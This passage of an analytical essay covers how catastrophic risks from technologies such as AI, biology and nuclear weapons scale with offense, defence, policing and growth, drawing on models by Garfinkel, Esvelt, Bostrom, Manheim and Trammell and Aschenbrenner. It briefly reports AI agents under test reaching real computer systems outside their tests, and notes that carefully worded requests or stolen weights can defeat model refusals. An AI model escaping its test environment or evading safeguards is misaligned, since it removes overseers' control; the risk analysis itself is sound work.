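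These counts can't include every fix, since Mozilla alone reported more. Anthropic also didn't update its list from May until about the start of September, so some repairs may be missing. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a large company can assign engineers to handle a large number of reports and a small open-source project can't. None of the figures shows how many attacks the repairs prevented.

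OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a different way when it began releasing the model in September 2026. It had classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers full access to those capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so ordinary customers can use the rest of the model while defenders get a head start. That head start depends on the refusals working. Bernardi and colleagues note that users can get around many safeguards with carefully worded requests, and that anyone who stole a model's weights could cheaply remove its safeguards.

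### How more investment can change the balance

Attackers and defenders will both get better at finding software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that growing investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model, a system has V flaws. The attacker finds a of them and the defender finds d, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

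usable flaws = a × (1 − d ÷ V).

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender always find equal numbers of them. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable flaws, because on average the defender will have found one of those 10. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. The number then falls, to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100.

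Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute the early rise to "gap exploitation", in which a stronger attacker takes better advantage of places the defender hasn't covered, and the later fall to "defensive saturation", in which the defender has covered nearly everything. They see the same pattern in ground warfare. In the 1930s France built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along part of its eastern border, but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France could perhaps have closed the gap, and the extra spending would have helped France more than Germany.

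The software model assumes that a defender who finds a flaw also removes it, which Project Glasswing's experience contradicts. Suppose each side finds 80 of the 100 flaws. If the defender repairs all 80, the attacker has 16 usable flaws, but if the defender repairs only 8, the attacker has about 74. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice programmers do, so defenders must find old flaws faster than new ones appear. Finally, the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. This probably makes it too pessimistic about defence, because attackers and defenders with similar AI tools may find many of the same flaws.

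*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* describes what happens when both sides invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many companies may not invest in defence. An attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing, even if the defender would have the advantage when both sides invest heavily.

In some contests, defenders may never reach saturation. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target. On average, 2 missiles get through if the attacker fires 10, and 20 get through if it fires 100. The attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more, because the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

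Biology might follow this pattern too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But defenders don't always need a separate cure for every disease, because a good respirator can block many airborne viruses, including ones nobody has identified.

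### Delay, detect, defend

Respirators are part of a broader program that Esvelt set out in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. He warned in 2022 that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to start a pandemic on their own. He based this estimate partly on the number of scientists with relevant doctorates, a measure with the same weakness as Sotos's count of genetics authors. The warning also depended on someone first identifying suitable viruses, and he knew of no credible example at the time.

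To delay that moment, Esvelt proposes a "pandemic test-ban treaty" against research that would identify such viruses. He also wants laboratories to carry liability insurance for catastrophic outcomes, so that the people who run an experiment pay for its risks. He estimates that screening all DNA orders could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.

Detection would rely on reading all the genetic material in samples instead of testing only for known diseases. Esvelt thinks this could reliably reveal any biological threat that was spreading exponentially, even one that caused no obvious illness at first. It would give people an earlier warning but would not by itself prevent infections.

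The defensive part aims to keep food, water, power, policing and health care running while the world eliminates the virus. Every essential worker would have protective equipment that is proven reliable in tests and comfortable enough to wear all day. Factories would need local supplies in case trade broke down. Buildings would have germicidal lights, which Esvelt says can remove more than 90% of germs from the air and surfaces within seconds and appear harmless to people. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a later report by Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and colleagues, adds better ventilation and rapid research into cures.

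Removing 90% of the germs in a room would not necessarily prevent 90% of infections, because people also infect each other at close range, and in homes and other places without the lights. The equipment would do little good if governments waited until after an outbreak to buy it, when everyone else wanted it too. Esvelt estimates that the whole program would cost a tiny fraction of what countries spend on their armed forces.

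Esvelt expects delay to work only for a time, and he wants it to last until countries can reliably contain a new pandemic. Toner supports a similar temporary delay for AI, but Esvelt hopes for stronger defences than she does. She hopes for enough resilience to survive attacks that she expects to happen, whereas he hopes to prevent nearly all infections.

### Developing protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a strategy he called differential technological development, in which societies would try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Ord supports the idea and thinks it may be easier to speed up the protection than to prevent the danger. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that physical limits must eventually cause economic growth to level off, so reaching that limit a little sooner matters less in the long run than the order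 in which technologies arrive.

The main objection is that defensive research can create new dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a tool that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Esvelt gives a more alarming example, in which researchers funded by a government agency planned to look for animal viruses that could cause pandemics and publish a list of them ranked by threat. They hoped to prevent natural outbreaks. Esvelt says that for more than a dozen years the agency, its scientists and even national security experts failed to notice that the list could also help a terrorist.

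Research like this might lower s and raise N, the number of able actors. If it halved s but tripled N, the yearly risk would rise by half.

The objection applies much less to defences such as ventilation, respirators and backup generators, which give an attacker almost no useful information. A search for software flaws or dangerous viruses produces information an attacker would want, so it is worth the risk only if defenders can act on the results before the information spreads. That is often possible for software flaws, which a company can repair before announcing them, but not for dangerous viruses, because researchers can't vaccinate the world before publishing a list of them.

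## Ways of exploiting the technology that nobody foresaw

Most safeguards work only against dangers that someone has already thought of, though some, such as masks and backup generators, can also help against unidentified ones. Police look for familiar preparations, and screening companies compare orders with lists of known threats. An attacker who finds a new way to exploit the technology may get past all such safeguards.

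Unforeseen risks can arise in four ways. The technology's first use may carry a hidden hazard. Someone may think of a new use for a tool that hasn't changed. Technologies that are harmless separately may become dangerous together. A later technique may make existing copies of a technology more dangerous than they were when they spread.

### Hazards hidden in the first use

The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but they had no measurements to check this against. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the worry was that the bomb would make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. In 1942 Oppenheimer and the physicist Arthur Compton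 concluded that confirming it would take further experiments. By the Trinity test in 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller and two colleagues wrote out the full argument in 1946, a year after the test. They made pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen and still found that hot air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion produced it. The margin of safety shrank at higher temperatures, so they were less sure about much larger bombs. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, though officials did not tell the experimenters directly why they wanted the data. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

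Scientists misjudged the fusion fuel of the Castle Bravo bomb when they calculated its yield in 1954. They expected about six megatons and, according to Bostrom, at most eight, but the bomb yielded 15. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the exact reason for the error was still classified.

The planners also misjudged the fallout. The bomb exploded on a coral reef and threw up huge amounts of radioactive debris. The United States had to evacuate 236 Marshall Islanders. A Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard was 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health.

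Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo rather than Trinity. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, and the scientists had missed this as they missed the behaviour of Castle Bravo's fuel, the Trinity test would have ended life on Earth in 1945. That would have been close to what he calls a type-0 vulnerability.

A reassuring calculation is therefore only as good as the chance that it contains no serious mistake. Bostrom makes this point about physics experiments, citing work by Toby Ord and colleagues. In symbols, if f is the chance that the calculation is seriously flawed,

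chance of disaster = (1 − f) × (chance if the calculation is sound) + f × (chance if it is flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed. If a flaw would mean that the true chance is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

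Rivalry can lead people to accept a hazard even after they have found it. Bostrom imagines that careful work before the Trinity test had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1%, and that another ten years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

### New uses for an old tool

The airliners that al-Qaeda flew into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon in 2001 were ordinary passenger planes. Only the use was new. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, observed that the attackers were too few to fill a platoon and that their resources were trivial by a government's standards. In the formula for yearly risk, a new use for a common tool can raise N, the number of able actors, although nobody has made or bought anything new. (These attacks were far from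 an existential catastrophe, but the same thing could happen with a more dangerous tool.)

Some people had foreseen the danger. *Foresight — and Hindsight* quotes the Commission's report on two earlier warnings. In 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration said bin Laden might attempt a "suicide hijacking operation", but judged it unlikely. The command responsible for North American air defence considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but the planners put the idea aside as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea.

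These warnings look more impressive now than they did then, because analysts also imagine many attacks that never happen. The 9/11 Commission was wary of hindsight. It listed imagination as one of four failures, along with policy, capabilities and management. Imagining an attack achieves little unless someone with the power to prepare for it takes the possibility seriously.

The September 11 hijackers lost part of their advantage within hours. They had relied on passengers not knowing what they intended, so the news alone made the method harder to repeat. The second plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m. An hour later, the fourth plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania after passengers who knew about the other attacks forced it down. Airlines later fitted stronger cockpit doors, which they could do because they knew where all their planes were.

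### Harmless technologies that fail together

In Bostrom's urn analogy, the danger comes from drawing one black ball. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, proposes that white and gray balls could be enough. Each useful technology might make people depend on more things that can fail, until a single shock brought down civilization, even without an attack.

He uses farming as an example. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized chips, an internet connection and software on a distant server. If the server fails, many farms may be in trouble at once, with no neighbour able to help.

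Suppose a system needs all of its n components, and that component i fails in a given year with probability F_i. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails in that year is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_n).

If a system has 20 components that each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. With 100 components, it is about 63%. If each of the 100 components has an equally reliable backup that fails independently, the chance that any component fails along with its backup falls to about 1%.

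Backups may share a weakness. Carmakers bought metallic paint from several suppliers to avoid depending on any one. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they learned that all these suppliers got their pigments from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12% to 13% of a firm's direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

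Markets may not correct this. A company that goes bankrupt loses at most everything it has, but the damage to its customers can be much larger, so it will spend less on reliability than society would want. Manheim adds that moderate spending could even make the eventual failure worse, because it would prevent the small failures that reveal a weakness, and people would go on building more complicated systems on top of that weakness.

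Manheim accepts that the hypothesis holds only if three assumptions are true. New technology must keep favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one essential system, such as agriculture or communications. Society must not become so rich that it can easily afford robustness, and weaknesses must stay hard to spot. Collapse would also require that people could not return to simpler systems, that failures were rare enough for complexity to build up first, and that either one failure set off others or many systems shared a weak point.

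Manheim's evidence shows that hidden dependence is common, but his examples are a paint shortage and a few hours without a sales database, which are far less severe than the collapse of civilization. Computer networks are also a counterexample, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. He replies that such designs protect against the faults their designers expected. Even if fragility never caused a collapse by itself, it could make a war or pandemic harder to survive. In the formula, that would raise s, the chance that an attempt nobody stops ends in existential catastrophe, and better policing would not lower s.

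### Later techniques that change existing copies

After a developer releases an AI model's weights, others can improve the model without repeating the original training. They can train it a little further on new examples, connect it to other software or give it more computing time for each problem. As Toner warned, a technique discovered later may work on models people have already downloaded.

Before releasing a model, a developer can test only the techniques that testers know about or can invent. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone when a new danger appears. It can't do this with downloaded copies, which people would keep even if every website removed the model.

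Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model, but only 100 of them have the skill to cause a catastrophe with it. Then someone publishes a technique that lets the model supply the missing skill. The number of people who could cause a catastrophe rises from 100 to 50,000 in the time it takes them to read about the technique and apply it. If that number had been doubling every two years, the same rise would have taken about 18 years.

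Export controls, secrecy and checks on buyers do not help against a jump like this, because everyone already has the model and needs only the technique. Defenders may have no time to prepare. Once a technology has spread widely, this is the most worrying kind of surprise, because a hazard hidden in the first use has probably shown itself by then, and fragility of Manheim's kind builds up over years. A new use for an old tool can also raise N suddenly, but in the case of airliners, the owners could change their planes.

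The jump might be much smaller in practice. An old model may be too limited for any technique to make it dangerous, and defenders can apply the same technique to their own copies. But developers cannot count on this, because they cannot reverse a model's release if they are wrong.

A technology can also become more dangerous because the world around it changes. Nielsen points out that whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems respond to it. As immunity fades, an old pathogen could become a greater threat without any advance in biology.

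### How patching time affects exposure

The number of pathways that people find each year depends on how many are left and how many people are looking. In a simple model,

pathways found per year = c × U × L,

where U is the number of undiscovered pathways, L is the number of people looking, and c is the chance that one person finds one particular pathway in a year.

Suppose there are 200 undiscovered pathways and c is one in 10,000. If 800 defenders and 200 potential attackers are looking, they find about 20 pathways in the first year. Defenders find 16 of them first, and attackers find 4. Suppose also that defenders can eventually close three-quarters of the pathways in each group. They can then close 12 of the pathways they found first and 3 of those attackers found first, but nobody can close the other 5.

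Patching time, T, is the number of years defenders need to close a pathway after they learn of it. Assume that attackers hear about a pathway as soon as defenders start work on it, because many people have to know what to change. Assume also that when attackers find a pathway first, defenders take a year to notice. One can then measure exposure in pathway-years, the number of years for which attackers know about each open pathway, added together. For the 15 pathways that defenders can close,

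exposure = 12 × T + 3 × (1 + T) = 3 + 15T.

| Patching time | Pathways defenders found first | Pathways attackers found first | Total exposure in pathway-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| One year | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Three years | 36 | 12 | 48 |

If each discovered pathway carries a one-in-10,000 chance of existential catastrophe for every year it stays unpatched, one year's discoveries add a risk of about 0.04% when patching takes a month and about 0.5% when it takes three years. In the three-year case, three-quarters of the risk comes from pathways that defenders found first.

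Hiring more people to look for pathways therefore increases exposure at first, unless defenders also have enough people to make the repairs. If the number of defenders doubles to 1,600, people find about 36 pathways in the first year, and defenders can close 27 of them. With a patching time of one year, exposure from that year's discoveries rises from 18 pathway-years to 30. The extra defenders help in the long run, because attackers find only about 22 of the 200 pathways first instead of 40.

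The 5 pathways that nobody can close need different treatment. Suppose defenders find 4 of them first. If they publish, attackers will permanently know about all 4. If they keep quiet, attackers have a 2% chance each year of finding any particular one, or about 18% over ten years. Defenders could use that time to build general protection, such as stocks of respirators, without saying exactly what it is for.

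Some real pathways are harder to find than others. People tend to find the easy ones first, so a drop in discoveries doesn't mean that few remain. Manheim notes that serious software flaws can remain undiscovered for years, through many versions of a program. New tools can also make everyone better at finding pathways, which raises c, and each new technique may add to U.

### What a safe record proves

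By 2026 the world had gone 81 years since the first nuclear explosion without an existential catastrophe. If the yearly risk, h, had been constant, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for that long would be e^(−81h), which is 5% when h is about 3.7%. Any higher constant risk would have made this outcome less than 5% likely, so about 3.7% is the upper limit on a constant yearly risk at 95% confidence.

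That limit is weak, because a risk of 3.7% a year, if it continued, would make a catastrophe over the next century about 98% likely. The record also isn't long enough to distinguish between much smaller risks. The chance of 81 years without a catastrophe is about 44% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 92% if it is 0.1%, so the record fits either figure.

The limit is even weaker if the risk has been growing. If it has doubled every ten years since 1945, most of the risk came recently, and the same calculation allows a yearly risk of about 21% today. The next ten years would then carry about as much risk as the previous 81 combined. The record since 1945 hardly applies to a technology that is only three years old. At the same level of confidence, three years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of about one catastrophe a year.

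Survivorship bias is another problem, because nobody would be alive to study a record that ended in extinction. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens inferences from the historical record. It matters less for disasters that leave many survivors, because people would remember them. Researchers can also study near misses. Bostrom notes that historians have found a disturbing number of Cold War incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, though scholars disagree about how much luck was involved in avoiding it.

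An easy way to destroy the world could exist even though nothing has destroyed it yet. Some people argue that it would have happened by now, and Nielsen considers this argument for ice-nine, an imaginary form of water that would turn ordinary water into more of itself. Water has never formed ice-nine by chance in billions of years. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a minute fraction have ever occurred, and a person who understood water well could search for the dangerous ones directly. New weapons usually come from this kind of understanding and rarely from chance.

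To show how a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nothing there has ever burned, and its inhabitants would think a planetary fire absurd. But once they learned enough chemistry, any of them could start one, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide.

Expert opinion may not be a better guide than the record. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well. He predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

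### Finding pathways early

Red-teaming means asking people to attack a system, or imagine attacking it, before a real enemy does. This increases the number of defenders looking for ways to exploit it. If each of 50 testers independently has a 2% chance of finding a particular pathway, there is about a 64% chance that at least one finds it. Testers with the same training may all miss it, so it helps to recruit people who think differently. In 2025 researchers found that DNA screening software needed updating because protein-design tools had improved.

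Red-teaming can also be dangerous in itself. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached real computer systems outside their tests. Testers therefore need to plan for their precautions failing, especially when testing for abilities that nobody has measured before.

A staged release, which starts with a few users, is good at revealing common problems but can miss rare ones. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a trial with 1,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The main advantage of a staged release is that the developer can still stop when a problem appears, but the developer loses that option once people can download their own copies. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want to delay open releases by only a year or two. A delay gives people time to discover techniques that would make a model more dangerous before it becomes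 impossible to withdraw.

Incident reporting works when small failures come before large ones, but it can't reveal a pathway whose first use is catastrophic. It also depends on people being willing to admit what went wrong. After Castle Bravo, American officials tried to control what the public could learn, and the news got out only because the fishing boat returned to Japan with a sick crew. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission gave a press conference that the National Security Archive calls generally misleading. An organization that causes an accident often has reasons to hide it, so reports are more reliable when the law requires them and an outside body can investigate.

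A bounty is a payment to an outsider who finds a flaw and reports it privately. Bounties suit software because a researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw without hurting anyone, and the owner can then fix it. They bring in people the developer would never have thought to hire, but a criminal may offer more for the same information.

A bounty for new ways to cause a pandemic would be a terrible idea, because it would pay people to find vulnerabilities that nobody could fix. The search can be tempting even without the money. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he feels a strong pull to work out whether there is an easy way to make a nuclear weapon or a dangerous pathogen, but he thinks scientists should resist that pull.

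## How total risk rises, levels off or falls once the parts are combined

A dangerous technology spreads while police try to stop its misuse and other people build defences against it. An example with invented numbers shows how these processes combine. Two actors can make the technology when it is created, and the number who can, N, then doubles every two years. Each actor has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe (p × q × s).

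The yearly risk starts at 0.002% and rises to 0.064% by year 10 and about 2% by year 20. The accumulated hazard since the year of creation is 0.059 by year 20 and 1.89 by year 30, which correspond to cumulative risks of about 6% and 85%.

The table compares this case with four others, each of which changes one thing.

| Cumulative risk by | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | All time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
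| No countermeasures | 0.18% | 5.7% | 85% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Police stop 90% of attempts | 0.02% | 0.6% | 17% | 99.8% | 100% |
| N doubles every four years | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 11% | 100% |
| Defences halve s every two years from year 10 | 0.18% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Defences halve s every year from year 10 | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Stopping 90% of attempts lowers the risk by year 30 from 85% to 17%. The risk still follows the same curve, but 6.6 years later, as it would if p were cut tenfold. If N doubled every four years instead, the delay would be 13.3 years, so policing helps more when the technology spreads slowly.

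In the fourth row, s falls exactly as fast as N rises, so the yearly risk stays at 0.064%. The cumulative risk passes 50% only after about 1,090 years, but it never stops rising. In the last row, s falls faster than N rises, so the yearly risk shrinks and the cumulative risk levels off.

The total risk depends heavily on when the defences start. Delaying the start of the yearly halving from year 10 to year 20 raises the total risk over all time from 0.36% to 11%. Delaying it to year 30 raises the total to 98%, because most of the danger then comes before the defences have any effect.

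### When the sum stays finite

Long-run survival requires the yearly risk to have a finite sum over all future time. When N grows at a constant rate k and p × q × s shrinks at a constant rate d, the hazard still to come after a date t is

h(t) ÷ (d − k),

provided that d is larger than k. Otherwise the sum is infinite. In the last row of the table, d is 0.69 and k is 0.35, so the hazard still to come after year 10 is 0.00064 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.0018.

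No single improvement, however large, can meet this condition while N keeps growing. A new defence that cut s a thousandfold in year 10 and never improved again would delay the rise in total risk by about 20 years. Steady improvement is also hard to sustain. Halving s every year for 20 years means cutting it a millionfold, and few defences have ever improved like that. The condition becomes much easier to meet once N stops growing, because any steady percentage fall in p × q × s is enough.

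No policy on technology could strictly satisfy the condition, because natural risks would remain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave those risks out. At the natural rate they cite, the cumulative risk would take at least 600,000 years to reach 50%, so leaving them out makes little difference to present decisions about a technology.

### Faster progress and total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that even if technology is dangerous, faster progress usually lowers state risk, as long as all technology speeds up together.

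The argument starts from how long the world spends at each level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through levels that carry a risk of 0.2% a year before it reaches safe ones. If the passage takes 50 years, the accumulated hazard is 0.1 and the risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the passage takes 25 years and the risk is about 4.9%. The faster passage is safer because the world spends less time at the risky levels, although people living through it might think it more dangerous because those levels arrive sooner.

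If further progress can never make the world safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. A temporary acceleration can't make it more likely, though it can make it happen sooner. Stagnation at a risky level also makes catastrophe certain, even if further progress could have led to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the hazards of biotechnology again. If this cycle repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

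The conclusion depends heavily on the words "all technology", and the paper gives an example of what happens without them. The yearly risk in this example is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1 ÷ (1 + t)², however the technology changes. If the technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the accumulated hazard is 2, which leaves about a 14% chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the accumulated hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

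The worked example behaves the same way. The next table starts from the example's safest case, in which N doubles every two years and defences halve s every year from year 10.

| What changes | Total risk over all time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36% |
| Everything happens twice as fast, including the defences | 0.18% |
| Everything happens half as fast, including the defences | 0.72% |
| Only the spread of the technology is twice as fast | 100% |
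| Only the spread of the technology is half as fast | 0.08% |

Slowing everything doubles the total risk, while slowing only the spread cuts it by almost four-fifths. Two people who agree on every number in the example could still disagree about whether delay is good, if only one of them expects it to slow the defences too.

Transition risk depends instead on how the danger responds to the pace of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to the pace raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ = 1, the Russian roulette case, the pace does not affect the total risk. If ζ = 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk and halves the time, so the accumulated hazard doubles. If ζ = 0.5, doubling the pace cuts the accumulated hazard by about 29%. Nobody has measured ζ for any technology. A value above 1 seems plausible where haste leaves less time to check each step. Stopping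 development entirely, however, would remove transition risk whatever ζ is.

### Whether richer societies will pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason, not covered so far, why technology would become safer. They argue that people will pay for safety once they are rich enough. Economists have described a similar pattern for pollution, called an environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution can rise while a country industrializes and fall after it becomes wealthy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their version an existential risk Kuznets curve.

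In their model a planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that society keeps. The rest is what it gives up for safety, through spending or through bans on profitable but risky activities. The yearly risk is

h = c × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology and c is a constant. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the technology doubles the risk, while halving x cuts it by three-quarters. A society whose technology doubled could put the whole gain into safety, consume as much as before and face half the risk.

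How much consumption the planner gives up for safety depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is above 1, extra consumption eventually adds so little that the planner keeps shifting resources to safety, and the yearly risk falls fast enough for its sum to be finite. When γ is exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the sum to be finite. When γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

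The simulation can be read as starting in 1949. The yearly risk is about 0.1% today, a level chosen to match a well-known figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and it peaks at just under 0.2% around the middle of this century. It then falls slowly, in the long run by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points.

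Growth has to be fast for this to work. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to be greater than 5 with the simulation's values (after correcting a sign in the printed formula). Otherwise the planner would not become rich quickly enough to make the sum finite.

A good policy response can also make speed less harmful when the risk is transitional. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), instead of below 1. This result assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. The assumption fails for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

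There is some evidence that rich societies turn towards safety. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) lists the rising share of research spending that goes to health, the growing cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules since 1970, and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. All three fit the theory, but people buy health care and clean air largely for their own benefit, while nearly all the benefit of preventing extinction goes to others, including people not yet born.

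The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. He questions the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, showed how much the value of reducing risk depends on this hypothesis. Suppose that every century is equally valuable and that the risk per century stays constant. If the risk is 20%, halving it for this century alone adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future that lasts five centuries on average, which is worth half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds one point to the chance of reaching a future that lasts 50 centuries on average, which is also worth half a century. So a higher risk does not make reducing it more valuable. Reducing it becomes overwhelmingly important only if survivors can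 expect a long and safe future, and Thorstad calls that a questionable empirical assumption in *High risk, low reward*.

Riley Harris's summary of the paper describes the three arguments for the hypothesis that Thorstad rejects. The first is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but nobody has stated this precisely enough to test. The second is that people will settle other planets, but that would give little protection against hostile AI or bioterrorism. The third, which Thorstad thinks is the best, is the Kuznets curve. He criticized a 2020 version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, in which consumption drove the risk. He argued that technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks, that spending more on safety might not reduce them enough, and that real governments may not behave like the planner in the model.

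Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands his criticism. They do answer the first objection, because technology now raises the risk directly in their model. The second remains, because the model works only if β is larger than α, meaning that spending on safety can lower risk faster than technology raises it. They give reasons to expect this but don't measure either number for a pathogen or an AI system. Aschenbrenner conceded in his 2020 paper that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research has rapidly diminishing returns.

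The third objection also remains, and the economics of races strengthens it. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals compete to deploy very capable AI first. A catastrophe would harm them all equally, whoever caused it, so the risk does not affect each rival's decision whether to hurry, however bad the catastrophe would be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise accepts that societies will buy enough safety only if nothing, such as a lack of coordination, prevents them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that poor policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also say their work is not a case against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

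Some readers of Harris's summary raised a different complaint. They said that many people believe in the time of perils because they expect advanced AI to protect humanity permanently if its creation goes well, but Thorstad mentions such AI only in a footnote. Another reader replied that no paper can answer every argument at once, and that the one about AI badly needs proof. AI that protected humanity permanently would make the sum finite, but the transition risk of building it would have to be added to the total.

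### What forecasters expect

Clancy infers the shape of the curve from a forecasting tournament instead of assuming it. The organizers recruited 170 people, about half of them experts in the relevant subjects and half superforecasters. Each group first forecast and debated separately. Experts and superforecasters then debated together, and everyone could revise their forecasts. Many participants spent dozens of hours on the task.

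One question asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100, an engineered pathogen would have killed more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median answers were 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%, and the experts' were 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%. These answers imply an average yearly risk for each period. For example, the probability the superforecasters gave to no such pandemic falls from 99.75% by 2030 to 98.5% by 2050, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.06% between those dates. Counting from 2022, when the tournament took place, the implied yearly risks are as follows.

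| | To 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

An increase in risk from one period to the next suggests when the time of perils begins, and the size of the increase suggests how bad the perils are. Clancy's two-period calculation treats the change as a single jump. He also compares engineered pandemics with natural ones, because forecasters might expect more pandemics of every kind. Superforecasters put the engineered risk at half the natural risk before 2030 and somewhat above the natural risk after 2050.

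The experts' answers imply that the risk falls by about six-sevenths after 2050, which Clancy's single jump can't represent. Perhaps they expect defences to catch up. But the medians for different dates may come from different people, and 2100 is so far away that many may have added only a token amount to their answer for 2050.

Clancy then asks whether speeding up science would be good. Leaving extinction aside, the benefits to health and income would outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers added less than about 0.15% to yearly mortality, and the forecasts are well below that. Extinction changes the answer, because Clancy estimates that the experts' figure for its yearly risk is 140 times higher than the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figure makes faster science harmful on balance if the long-run future is valued at more than 100 years of present welfare,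 but the threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figure. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and his preferred estimate is that spending on science has a social return about 70 times that of giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

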